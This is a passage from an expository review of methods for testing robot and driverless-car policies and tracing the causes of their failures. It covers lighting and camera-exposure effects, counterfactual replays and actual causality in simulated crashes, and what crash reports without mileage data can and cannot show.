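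The probable reason is automatic exposure, which compensates for a dark room, for example by collecting light for longer in each frame. Both cameras were on this setting when Cowling checked them after the runs. Longer exposures can blur moving objects, but after correcting for brightness, Cowling found the wrist camera's pictures as sharp in dim light as in normal light. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, because the study has no runs with the exposure locked. Locking it at its training setting should make the pictures darker in a darker room, and the policies might then fail more often.

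The room's illuminance changed more than tenfold but the policies' input changed little, so the lack of a correlation is not evidence that the policies are robust to dark pictures. With TaxiNet, by contrast, the recorded condition did correlate with failure, because it accompanied something else.

In *LEGS*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the camera setting itself. Their humanoid robot had to pick up an orange, carry it to a low table and put it on a plate. The same trained policies succeeded in 23 of 60 runs with fixed exposure and white balance, and in 18 of 60 with both on automatic. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). They did not dim the room for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether automatic exposure protects a policy in poor light.

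### What else differed between the two days

Cowling's two conditions differed in more than the amount of light. Cowling darkened the room by switching off the lamps and screening the windows, which also changed the colour and direction of the light. The bright and dim runs took place on consecutive days, with the policies in the same order each time. One operator, who knew which condition was being tested, placed the ball by hand and judged the result.

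The bright condition was close to training in lux, but its front-camera pictures were warmer and 47% more saturated than those in the training recordings. The pictures from the dim room matched the recordings closely in colour. If familiar colours help a policy, the dim room's colours may have hidden some of the harm from dimmer light.

The operator accidentally repeated the Diffusion Policy's ten runs in dim light ten minutes after they ended, which gave a rare measure of how much the results vary by chance. The policy succeeded in seven of ten runs both times, but the outcome was the same at only six of the ten ball positions. Two unrelated sets of runs with a 70% success rate would agree, on average, at 5.8 of ten positions (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%). Ten positions are too few to prove that the ball's position made no difference. Across the two light levels, outcomes matched in 29 of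 40 cases, compared with 23.6 expected by chance, so some positions were probably harder than others. But an analyst could learn almost nothing about the effect of light from a single position where the arm succeeded in bright light and failed in dim light.

### Brighter pictures and more successes

One result did seem to show an effect of light. In the dim room, runs with brighter front-camera pictures succeeded more often (correlation r = 0.40 on a scale from −1 to 1, p = 0.02). Perhaps even the small loss of brightness that remained in the pictures made the task harder.

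Cowling did not conclude that the brightness of the pictures affected success, because the brightness figure is an average over the whole run. That average depends on where the arm was, how the ball moved and how long the run lasted, all of which depend on how well the run went. Success may therefore have affected the brightness.

Other details also count against an effect of light. Each policy ran in its own block, at a slightly different light level and with a different success rate, so differences between policies could produce part of the correlation. The correlation was weaker within policies (p = 0.06). A similar but weaker tendency appeared in the bright room (p = 0.16), where dimness could not be the cause. The wrist camera's images had darkened far more but showed no such correlation (p = 0.74).

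Cowling suggests using the brightness of the first frame instead. The policy has not yet acted at that point, so its success or failure cannot have affected the picture. The same precaution applies to any condition that an analyst measures during a run, such as a drone's average speed or its average distance from obstacles.

### Why lighting tests disagree

Simulated tests often find that lighting strongly affects a policy's success rate. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models, which are policies that turn camera pictures and a written instruction into robot commands, on simulated household tasks under seven kinds of changed condition. The lighting tests changed the light's colour and direction, the highlights on objects, and whether objects cast shadows. Under these changes, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 4.4%, π0's from 94.2% to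 79.6% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 97.1% to 85.8%. Newer models do better on the benchmark as a whole. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across all seven kinds of change, 2.1 points above π0.5.

Cowling suggests that part of the disagreement comes from the camera. A simulator changes the rendered picture directly, and no automatic exposure corrects it before it reaches the policy. The "light" condition in *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) also avoids this correction on a real arm, because it multiplies the pixel values after the camera has taken the picture, as it does in simulation. This tests how the policy handles altered pictures, while turning down the lamps tests the policy and the camera together.

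The kind of lighting change also matters, because automatic exposure can brighten a whole picture but cannot remove a shadow or a coloured patch. In *TUCO* (2026), a robot had to insert a peg into a hole. When the researchers put a coloured light strip around both, the best policy's success rate dropped from 82.5% to 25%, and the next best policy's from 75% to 15%. TaxiNet's afternoon failures fit this pattern, since the network did well in the brightest light of the day and badly when part of the picture was in shadow.

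Even in the real world, though, results vary between policies and tasks. In *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (2026), a change of lighting cut one policy's success rate on a gear-assembly task from 90% to 50%, while another's stayed at 100%. Of the factors that *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested on a real robot, lighting had the smallest effect and distracting objects the largest.

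Simulated tests also give mixed results. In *RoboLab* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs under dim, overexposed, coloured and shadowed light, including 500-fold changes in intensity. The samples were small and covered two simple tasks, but they show that a change in simulated light does not always lower the success rate much.

A policy's cameras may explain some of this variation. Under the lighting changes in LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT lost 11.3 points, while a version trained without a wrist camera lost 27.1. When Fei and colleagues replaced the outside camera's picture with a black one, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time. They conclude that light mainly affects the outside view, while the close-up wrist view stays fairly stable. The blackout test shows that these policies can often manage with the wrist camera alone, but it doesn't test whether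 light changes the wrist camera's picture. In Cowling's dark room, the wrist camera's picture changed more than the outside camera's.

The fairest comparison makes the same change in a simulator and on a real robot. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) did this for one policy on five tasks, under normal conditions and six changes, including the colour of the light. Simulated success rates accounted for about half of the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.49). The simulator was better at predicting relative effects. As percentages of the success rate under normal conditions, simulated and real results differed by 12.3 points on average. Some of that gap must be chance, because there were only 20 real runs per setting. Simulators of this kind therefore seem to be a reasonable guide to which changes do the most harm, but a poor guide to how often a real robot will fail.

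Neural-network simulators, which generate the next image from the robot's action, seem to be less reliable. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) moved, turned or resized objects in ways that changed a policy's success rate. Seven such simulators understated the change in 95.2% of cases on one set of tasks.

A test cannot isolate the effect of light if it changes other conditions at the same time. Chen, Cao and Shou (2026) report in *Where Success Breaks* that their best policy succeeded in 84.4% of runs under familiar conditions and 72.2% under "unseen" ones. The unseen condition replaced even lighting at 980 lux with light from one side at 560 lux, but it also changed the tablecloth and background and moved the objects. Even with precise lux values, nobody can tell from this comparison how much of the 12-point drop was due to light.

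### Inputs that a policy ignores

A policy may also seem robust to a condition because it ignores the input that conveys the condition. Fei and colleagues found that rewording the instructions hurt most models less than they had expected. When they then deleted the instructions, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate hardly changed on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually still fetched the original object.

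The policy had apparently learned to associate each scene with one action, as the agent in the T-shaped maze had learned to follow the floor. The instruction had always matched the scene, so a policy that ignored the instruction could still score well.

Morgan and colleagues suspect the same of ACT in their own tests. Rewording the instruction lowered ACT's success rate by less than 1%, while π0.5 lost 19% on one-arm tasks and 24% on two-arm tasks. But ACT's behavior also barely changed when the researchers gave it the instruction for a different task. Testing only reworded instructions would therefore make ACT look like the safer choice, even though an operator probably could not redirect it by changing the instruction.

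## What caused this particular failure?

Tests that black out cameras, delete instructions or switch off shadows show what a policy responds to over many runs. After a crash, an investigator usually wants to know about one run, such as whether this drone would have missed this tree if there had been no wind. Philosophers call the cause of one particular event a token cause or an actual cause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* explains. Knowing how wind affects the failure rate helps with the investigator's question but usually can't settle it.

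### From a failure rate to one crash

On clear days, the invented drone failed in 2% of calm runs and 3% of windy ones. Suppose it crashes on a clear, windy day. Out of 100 flights in those conditions, three would crash, and two of the same 100 would have crashed in calm air. Those two may be among the three, in which case wind caused only one of the crashes. Or wind may have prevented those two crashes, for example by pushing the drone away from a tree, and caused all three that did happen. The failure rates are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether wind caused this crash.

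Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, define the probability of causation as the chance that an outcome which followed a supposed cause would not have happened without it. If the failure rates come from a sound experiment, this probability lies in the range

1 − 1/RR ≤ probability of causation ≤ 1

where RR is the failure rate with the condition divided by the rate without it. (The lower limit is zero if RR is below 1, and the upper limit drops below 1 only if the two failure rates add up to more than 100%.)

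For the crash on the clear day, RR is 1.5, so the probability that wind caused it is between 33% and 100%. For a crash in wind and fog, where the failure rates are 32% with wind and 3% without, the probability is at least 91%. The average rates for all weather would give a lower limit of 86% for both crashes and hide this difference.

Courts in civil cases often ask whether a cause is more likely than not. A risk ratio above 2 guarantees that the probability of causation is above 50%, but Dawid and colleagues warn that a ratio below 2 doesn't show that the probability is 50% or lower.

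More flights would measure the failure rates more precisely but would not narrow the range. According to *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021), these limits are the best available without further information or assumptions. Evidence about the steps between cause and outcome can help, but *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) finds that the gain can be modest even under ideal conditions. The uncertainty remains because nobody can make the same flight twice, once with wind and once without, although an investigator can do this in a simulator that repeats runs exactly.

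### Crashes with several causes

The simplest way to use such a replay is the but-for test, which removes one thing and checks whether the crash still happens. This test fails when another cause would have been enough to produce the same outcome. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest. If one match is enough to start the fire, removing either arsonist alone would not have prevented it, so the test identifies neither as a cause. Actual causality, a framework developed by the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern, handles such cases by considering several changes together.

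Elimelech and colleagues apply the framework to a simulated car that a neural controller must drive to the end of a track without hitting obstacles. They treat the controller as a black box and keep the shape of the track fixed, but they can remove each obstacle separately. An explanation may include only obstacles that the car's sensors observed, because the others cannot have influenced its path.

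They also record which obstacle the car hit. If they recorded only "crash", removing an obstacle could replace one collision with another, and the analyst might explain the wrong one.

In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of explanation:

- A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when the analyst removes all the others.
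- A necessary explanation is a set of obstacles whose removal from the full scene changes the outcome.

Both sets must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of the set would do. In their example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation, since the car crashes in the same way with only those three on the track. Yet removing obstacle 3 from the full scene doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also sufficient. Removing 1 and 3 together does change the outcome, so they form a necessary explanation, although those two obstacles could not reproduce the crash by themselves. (Removing obstacle 6 also prevents this crash, but only because the car can't hit an obstacle that isn't there.)

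The two kinds of explanation have different uses. A tester who wants more examples of a rare crash can keep obstacles 3, 5 and 6 and vary the rest of the scene. To prevent the crash, an engineer needs to know about obstacles 1 and 3.

An obstacle can be necessary for a crash in the full scene without belonging to every set of obstacles sufficient to cause one. A companion study, *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), gives an example. Obstacles 7, 8 and 9 reproduce a crash by themselves, but removing obstacle 0 from the full scene prevents it. Without obstacle 0, the other obstacles must steer the car away from a crash that 7, 8 and 9 would otherwise cause. Because obstacles can protect the car as well as endanger it, analysts have to search for necessary and sufficient causes separately.

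Testing one object at a time can miss objects that matter. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes each object in turn from a simulated driving scene and measures how the car's behaviour changes. If two objects each force the car to stop, removing only one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) instead adds each object to an empty scene, which would reveal both. But that method would miss obstacles that cause a crash only in combination.

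### How much each obstacle contributed

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure called the degree of responsibility. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each vote for the winner is decisive and has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any one vote became decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. The measure ignores intentions and has no moral meaning.

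For the car, an obstacle's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it, or 0 if there is none. Obstacles 1 and 3 each have a responsibility of 1/2.

Obstacles with these equal scores may have played different parts in the crash. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's arrives. In a model that includes whose rock hit the bottle, Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a responsibility of 1/2 and Billy 0. In a model that includes only who threw, both count as causes. The analysis of the car is closer to the second model, since it records only which obstacles were present and how the run ended. Perhaps obstacle 3 turned the car towards obstacle 6, and obstacle 1 would have done so only if 3 had been missing. To find out, an analyst could remove obstacle 1 alone and compare the car's path with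 the original. If the path stays the same, obstacle 1 played no part in the actual crash.

Removing obstacles is also a crude intervention. In the crash that obstacles 7, 8 and 9 can reproduce, removing any one of five obstacles prevents it, so all five have a responsibility of 1. Yaacov and colleagues therefore also move obstacles, and give a higher score to those that need only a small shift:

responsibility = 1 / (1 + d)

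where d is the distance between the original scene and the closest changed scene that avoids the crash and involves that obstacle. From 200 trial changes, they estimated scores of 0.90 for obstacle 8, 0.66 for 9 and 0.55 for 7, but only 0.38 and 0.36 for the two obstacles outside the sufficient explanation.

### Searching for an explanation

With 15 obstacles there are 32,767 sets that an analyst could remove, and each test needs a new simulation. Yaacov and colleagues use estimates of responsibility to decide which sets to try. Their algorithm for necessary explanations works as follows:

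1. Replay the crash and list the obstacles that the car observed and that the analyst is allowed to change.
2. Change random groups of these obstacles, run each altered scene, and keep the groups that changed the outcome.
3. Discard any group that contains a smaller successful one, and calculate each obstacle's responsibility from the groups that remain.
4. Remove the obstacle with the highest responsibility, then the top two, then the top three, until the outcome changes.
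5. Test the subsets of the removed obstacles to find the smallest one that still changes the outcome.

Poor estimates in step 3 slow the search but don't invalidate its answer, because the algorithm checks the final set by simulation. It always finds an answer if removing all the obstacles on the list changes the outcome. However, step 5 looks only among the obstacles removed in step 4, so an equally valid explanation may exist elsewhere in the scene.

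The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,500 crashes in two driving simulators, the simple LiteRacer and the more realistic MetaDrive, with 15 to 19 obstacles per scene. They did not allow it to change the obstacle that the car had hit. They compared it with an exhaustive search that tries single obstacles first, then pairs, then triples and so on. On a short, narrow, winding LiteRacer track with 15 obstacles, the algorithm's guided search took 161 runs and the exhaustive search took 442.

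The guided search needed 5% to 78% fewer runs in each of the 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles. The saving was generally smaller in MetaDrive. In simple scenes, the random trials in step 2 can use more runs than they save. When Elimelech and colleagues searched for sufficient explanations with only six obstacles, the exhaustive search took a median of 64 runs, while the guided search took at least 137 to find equally small ones.

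### Repairing the scene

A necessary explanation also suggests how to alter a failing scene so that the car avoids the crash. Yaacov and colleagues use a third of their simulation runs to find necessary explanations. They use the rest to move the obstacles in those explanations at random, keeping every other obstacle where it was.

They compared this with two other methods. One moves obstacles at random and returns the closest scene that avoids the crash. The other is DeCaF, from *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026). DeCaF learns from passing and failing runs which inputs are likely to pass, proposes changes to the failing input, and checks them in the simulator.

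In LiteRacer, random search succeeded every time, so success rates there say little about the value of causal explanations. MetaDrive was harder. With 100 simulation runs per crash and 19 obstacles, the methods found a repair for this many of the 20 crashes on each track:

| MetaDrive track | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved | 18 | 14 | 16 |
| Straight | 14 | 5 | 6 |
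| Mixed | 16 | 9 | 10 |

Necessary explanations also produced repaired scenes that were closer to the originals. With 400 runs on the same tracks, the average distance was 0.13 to 0.21 for necessary explanations, 0.21 to 0.39 for DeCaF and 0.29 to 0.42 for random search. DeCaF may have been at a disadvantage because its designers built it for systems with changing input signals, such as throttle and brake, rather than for scenes full of obstacles.

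The success counts may also be too high for all three methods. Yaacov and colleagues describe the goal as a scene in which the car passes, but they define a valid repair as one that avoids the original failure. By that definition, a scene would count as repaired if the car missed obstacle 6 but hit a different obstacle.

### A red truck and a braking threshold

Moving obstacles fixes the scene without changing the policy. Engineers can also look for a cause inside conventional driving software. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated car that stopped without warning in a roundabout. The car used LAV, a driving system made of separate modules. A neural network had estimated a probability of about 0.2 that the car needed to brake, apparently because a red truck ahead looked a little like a red traffic light. The software brakes whenever this estimate exceeds 0.1.

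ROCAS replays an accident in a simulator and searches for a small change to the scene that prevents it. In this case, removing the truck prevented the accident. ROCAS then compares the messages that the software modules exchanged in the two runs, identifies the module that diverged first, and searches that module's settings for a small change that also prevents the accident. Raising the braking threshold to 0.5 let the car drive through with the truck still there, but raising the speed limit made no difference.

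The truck and the threshold both pass the but-for test, so each is a cause of the stop. Engineers will probably care more about the threshold, since they can change it but can't keep red trucks off the road.

Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types and traced 10 of the types to a setting. The other two involved missing features, such as a way to avoid side collisions. Narrowing the search to one module was essential because Baidu's Apollo software has 1,114 settings, and a search through all modules found nothing in 12 hours.

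A setting that prevents one accident may cause others. For a different type of needless stop, ROCAS raised the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which could make the car ignore real red lights. The researchers tested the new settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs and found higher success rates, but those runs may include few situations where the car must brake.

A single neural policy that turns sensor readings directly into steering and braking has no threshold to adjust. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that, for such a policy, ROCAS could identify the truck but not the faulty part of the system.

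### Testing a language model's explanation

Investigators can also start with a possible cause and test it. In *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the records of a failed simulated drive and proposes an explanation, such as "another vehicle partly blocked the route and the car did not slow down". To test this explanation, the model suggests new scenes that keep the supposed cause but change other details, such as the weather, and a simulator runs them.

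A second collision isn't enough to confirm the story, because two collisions can come about in different ways. Reviewers therefore check the videos and logs to see whether the same sequence of events led to the failure. (Cao and colleagues call this sequence the mechanism, but they mean events on the road.)

The researchers used six language models to produce 180 new scenes from 30 failures of the driving software Autoware. The car failed in some way in 94 scenes, but reviewers confirmed the original sequence of events in only 65. When the language models received just a summary of the scene and the type of failure, reviewers confirmed it in 53, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Including partial matches, the totals were 99 and 80 (p = 0.011). That p-value treats the 180 scenes as independent, although they come from only 30 failures, so the evidence is probably weaker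 than it looks.

Investigators can test whether the supposed cause is sufficient by keeping it and varying the rest of the scene. If the policy fails again in the same way, that supports the explanation. If it doesn't, the result is hard to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong or the new scene may be badly built. The failure might also recur without the supposed cause, and to test that, investigators would have to remove the blocking vehicle and change nothing else.

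### When a crash cannot be repeated

All these methods need a simulator that can reproduce the failure. Feng and colleagues used simulated accidents partly because companies rarely release data on real ones. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) proposes working from the recording of an incident alone, without rebuilding the scene. But a recording can't show what would have happened without the truck, so any cause inferred from it remains a hypothesis.

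Investigators must also be able to change one thing at a time. They can remove one obstacle without moving the others, but they can only replace the weather or lighting with different weather or lighting, so the answer depends on the replacement. A crash at dusk might not have happened at noon but might still have happened at night, so investigators have to decide which comparison matters.

Chance makes the result of a replay harder to interpret. Elimelech and colleagues assume that the scene alone determines how a run ends, but the delivery drone passed the tree in 55% of runs at a wind speed of 9 metres per second. If chance events during the flight made the difference, a successful replay without wind is only weak evidence that the wind caused the crash, because the drone would probably have passed on a second try with wind too. Reusing the random numbers from the original run can help,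 but removing an obstacle may change the order in which the simulator uses them.

The alternative is to replay each version many times, as *ReplayRCA* (2026) does for failures of language-model agents. Suppose the drone crashes in 90 of 100 replays with wind and 10 of 100 without it. If we ignore sampling error, the probability that wind caused the original crash is at least 1 − 10/90, or about 89%. This lower limit is again based on failure rates, but the rates now describe this particular flight instead of all windy flights.

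## What can road records show when nobody sets the conditions?

To test whether dusk endangers a driverless car, a tester can change the hour in a simulator and rerun the drive. Researchers can't control conditions on public roads, so they have to work with the crash reports that companies and the police file. Conditions on these roads occur together. Dusk, for example, comes with commuter traffic and a low sun, and either could explain crashes that seem to be caused by dusk. The reports also seldom show how many miles the cars drove in each condition, and they leave out trips that ended safely.

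### Crashes without miles

Take an invented fleet that has 100 crashes in 10 million miles, 60 of them by day and 40 at night. Day driving looks more dangerous until somebody looks up the mileage and finds that 90% of it was by day:

day: 60 crashes / 9 million miles = 6.7 per million miles

night: 40 crashes / 1 million miles = 40 per million miles

The crash rate is six times higher at night. If only 60% of the miles had been driven by day, the same 100 reports would have given day and night rates of 10 per million miles each, so the reports alone can't show whether the crash rate is higher at night.

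Human driving shows the same effect. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), a summary of two studies by the driverless-taxi company, people drive only 1.5% of their miles between midnight and 4 am. Even if the crash rate per mile in those hours were four times the average, only 6% of all crashes would happen then.

In the United States, researchers usually lack the mileage data to make this correction. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) explains that police records don't show whether a car's automation was on. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but not automated mileage. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that such reports are useful for monitoring incidents but cannot support risk comparisons by themselves,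 because a company that drives more has more opportunities to crash.

### Which crashes enter the records

Dividing crashes by miles driven doesn't make two sets of records comparable if they count different kinds of crashes. In 2019, companies testing automated cars in California reported 67 crashes in 2.6 million miles, or about 25 per million. Human drivers in the state had 187,211 collisions in 351 billion miles, or about 0.53 per million. The reported rate for automated cars was nearly 50 times as high, but the companies had to report property damage of any amount, while the human figure includes only collisions that killed or injured someone.

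People also don't report about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes to the police, according to an estimate in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Researchers can try to compare only serious crashes, but a sign of seriousness, such as a tow, may mean different things for automated and human-driven cars. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 federal reports in which only the automated car needed a tow, and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Operators often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted any crash with a tow as serious, reversing crashes seemed to be about ten times as common among automated cars' crashes as among human drivers'. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes were left.

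Injury rates are also misleading, because many driverless cars are empty. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. For driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference.

### The matched case-control study

A case-control study starts with outcomes that have already happened and looks back for differences in the circumstances. A study of dusk's effect on crashes would normally compare crashes with safe trips. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) instead compares automated cars' crashes with human drivers' crashes, so neither group includes safe trips.

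The researchers matched each of 548 crashes of automated cars in California with five crashes of human-driven cars at the same location or, if there were too few, at similar places within five miles. They also controlled for the type of road, the day of the week and the time of day. They used conditional logistic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic raises or lowers the odds that a crash in a group of six was the automated car's. If dusk had an odds ratio of 5.25 and only one crash in a group happened at dusk, with everything else equal, the model would give that crash a probability of 5.25/(5.25 + 5), or 51%, of being the automated car's. If dusk had no effect, the probability would be one in six.

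The table shows some of their results beside the shares from the study's supplement.

| Characteristic | Share of the 548 automated cars' crashes | Share of all human drivers' crashes collected | Matched odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 2.6% | 4.9% | 5.25 (2.55–10.79) |
| Turning | 10.8% | 10.5% | 1.99 (1.42–2.78) |
| Rain | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.34 (0.20–0.58) |
| Rear-end collision | 48.2% | 45.3% | 0.46 (0.32–0.66) |

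Abdel-Aty and Ding conclude that automated cars are safer in most situations but crash 5.25 times as often as human drivers at dawn or dusk, and about twice as often when turning. They suggest that sensors may adapt too slowly to changing light, and that turning at a busy junction requires more awareness of the surroundings than the cars have. They don't test either explanation.

An odds ratio from crashes alone cannot support the claim about how often the cars crash. For dusk, it is the product of two factors:

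odds ratio = [(A₁/A₀) / (H₁/H₀)] × [(a₁/a₀) / (h₁/h₀)]

A₁ and A₀ are the automated cars' crash rates per mile at dusk and at other times, and a₁ and a₀ are the miles they drove. H and h are the same quantities for human drivers. The first factor compares how much dusk raises each group's crash rate, and the second compares how much of its driving each group does at dusk. The crash reports don't include miles driven, so nobody can separate the two factors. The low odds ratio for rain, for example, could mean that automated cars cope well with rain or that companies keep them off wet roads.

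Even if both groups drove equally often at dusk, the odds ratio could be above 1 when automated cars crash less often than human drivers. Suppose automated cars crash once per million miles by day and twice at dusk, while human drivers crash four times per million miles at any hour. The odds ratio is then 2, although automated cars crash half as often as human drivers at dusk. According to the study's supplement, a direct comparison of the two groups is not viable because their exposure is so different.

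Matching crashes by place and time should make the driving patterns more alike. But two crashes matched to the same hour can differ in light, with one at dusk and the other in daylight, only if they happened at different times of year, the match on time was loose, or the people who filled in the reports judged the light differently. The reports do come from different people, since police record human drivers' crashes and companies report those of their own automated cars.

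The result for dusk also rests on only 14 crashes (2.6% of 548). Before matching, a smaller share of crashes happened at dawn or dusk for automated cars than for human drivers, with an odds ratio of about 0.5. Matching and adjustment can legitimately reverse a result, but Abdel-Aty and Ding don't give the share of matched human crashes that happened at dawn or dusk, so it's hard to tell what caused the reversal. The model also adjusts for crash severity and type. Light may affect both, so adjusting for them may distort the estimate.

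The automation also wasn't always driving. The wider data set includes 67 rear-end crashes in which an automated car ran into a human-driven one. In 72% of these, a person was driving the automated car. The study describes no step that removes such crashes from the matched set. Luis Ignacio Hojas, a lecturer at the Polytechnic University of Madrid, raised a related objection in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024). Hojas praised the data collection but said that the study doesn't describe the driving systems in detail and that its statistical approach blurs the specific problems behind the crashes.

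### What mileage data added

*Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), had mileage only for Waymo, which publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. The researchers read the companies' crash reports and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes.

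*Do time of day and day of week matter*, a study by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, adds traffic data on when people drive. Waymo's cars drive more in dense areas and late at night. Human drivers with the same mix of places and hours would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the crash rate of human drivers overall. Compared with that benchmark, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile over 127 million miles (95% interval 77% to 88%). Their injury-crash rate was lower in every period of the day and week examined.

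These results don't directly test the finding about dawn and dusk, because the researchers divided the day by clock time rather than light level. Dusk may still be harder for the cars than noon, but any such effect was too small to raise their injury-crash rate above the human rate in any of those periods. The earlier study also covered several companies and older software, so each finding could be correct for the cars studied.

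The finding about turning is harder to compare with Jang's. Jang used a language model to sort driverless cars' crashes from 2021 to 2024 by type. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human drivers' crashes. The case-control study counted any turn by the car itself, left or right, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. The language model could also have missed some turning crashes. When Jang counted every crash with a left turn or U-turn, the ratio was 0.57 to 0.76, but it rose to 1.24 after adjusting the human crashes to match the driverless cars' surroundings.

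A low share of turning crashes doesn't necessarily mean a low rate. If other drivers rear-ended driverless cars more often, the share of turning crashes would fall even if their number per mile stayed the same. Mileage data can show whether the rate is also low. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared rates for 11 groups of crash types with human benchmarks over 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

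When mileage data are unavailable, researchers sometimes use quasi-induced exposure. This method assumes that other drivers hit a car from behind roughly in proportion to how much it is on the road, so the number of times it is struck can stand in for its miles. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang found that driverless cars were the striking vehicle 0.12 times as often as they were the struck one, whereas the ratio for human drivers is 1.

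The mileage data can be used to check this method. Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often. Dividing 0.09 by 0.60 gives 0.15, close to Jang's estimate. But the method assumes that Waymo's cars and human drivers are struck equally often per mile, and Waymo's cars were struck less often. Using the number of times they were struck to estimate their mileage therefore gives too low a figure, so the method puts their rate of hitting others at 0.15 times the human rate when it was 0.09 times.

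### Patterns among crashes

Other researchers look for patterns within automated cars' crashes. In *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted 322 California crashes that happened in autonomous mode into 24 types of situation. The most common type, with 105 crashes, was "lead vehicle stopped", in which another driver runs into a stationary car from behind.

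The researchers searched the rear-end crashes for association rules, which link a combination of conditions to a type of crash. Under the best-supported rule, if an automated car has stopped at a signal near an intersection, the crash is of the "lead vehicle stopped" type. This holds in 97% of cases, 1.73 times the average for the crashes they compared. The rule is true almost by definition, since a car waiting at a signal is a stopped vehicle. It is not evidence that signals are dangerous, because the data exclude stops at signals that ended safely.

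The less obvious rules are based on little data. The researchers started with 342,153 rules, and some of the ones they selected apply to only about four crashes, so those rules could easily be chance findings.

Li and colleagues warn that association analysis can identify influencing factors but that correlation is not causation. They therefore used a structured method to trace the causes of 15 crashes at intersections, in which an analyst reads the report and links the driver's action to possible reasons for it. In nine of the 15 crashes, the other driver had run a stop sign or a red light. Ten happened at night, and the researchers suggest that drivers may have expected empty roads.

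The violations are good evidence of how those crashes happened. The explanation of why drivers committed them is much weaker, because a crash report can record that a driver ran a red light but not what the driver expected. Li and colleagues also classify the violations as habitual, which a single incident can't establish. They could not apply the method to the automated cars because the driving algorithms are black boxes, so their causal account covers only the human drivers and does not explain why the automated car failed to avoid the collision.

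### A regulator acts on a shared condition

A regulator may have to act before anyone can calculate a crash rate. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after four crashes in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA wanted to assess whether the software could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately.

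Four crashes are enough to raise a specific question that engineers can test. Glare, fog and dust all reduce what a camera can see, so grouping them turns several rare conditions into one plausible cause. A log that listed them separately might show no pattern. But four crashes can't show that the software is more dangerous in fog than in clear air, or more dangerous than a human driver in fog. Showing either would require knowing the miles driven in each condition, with and without the software.

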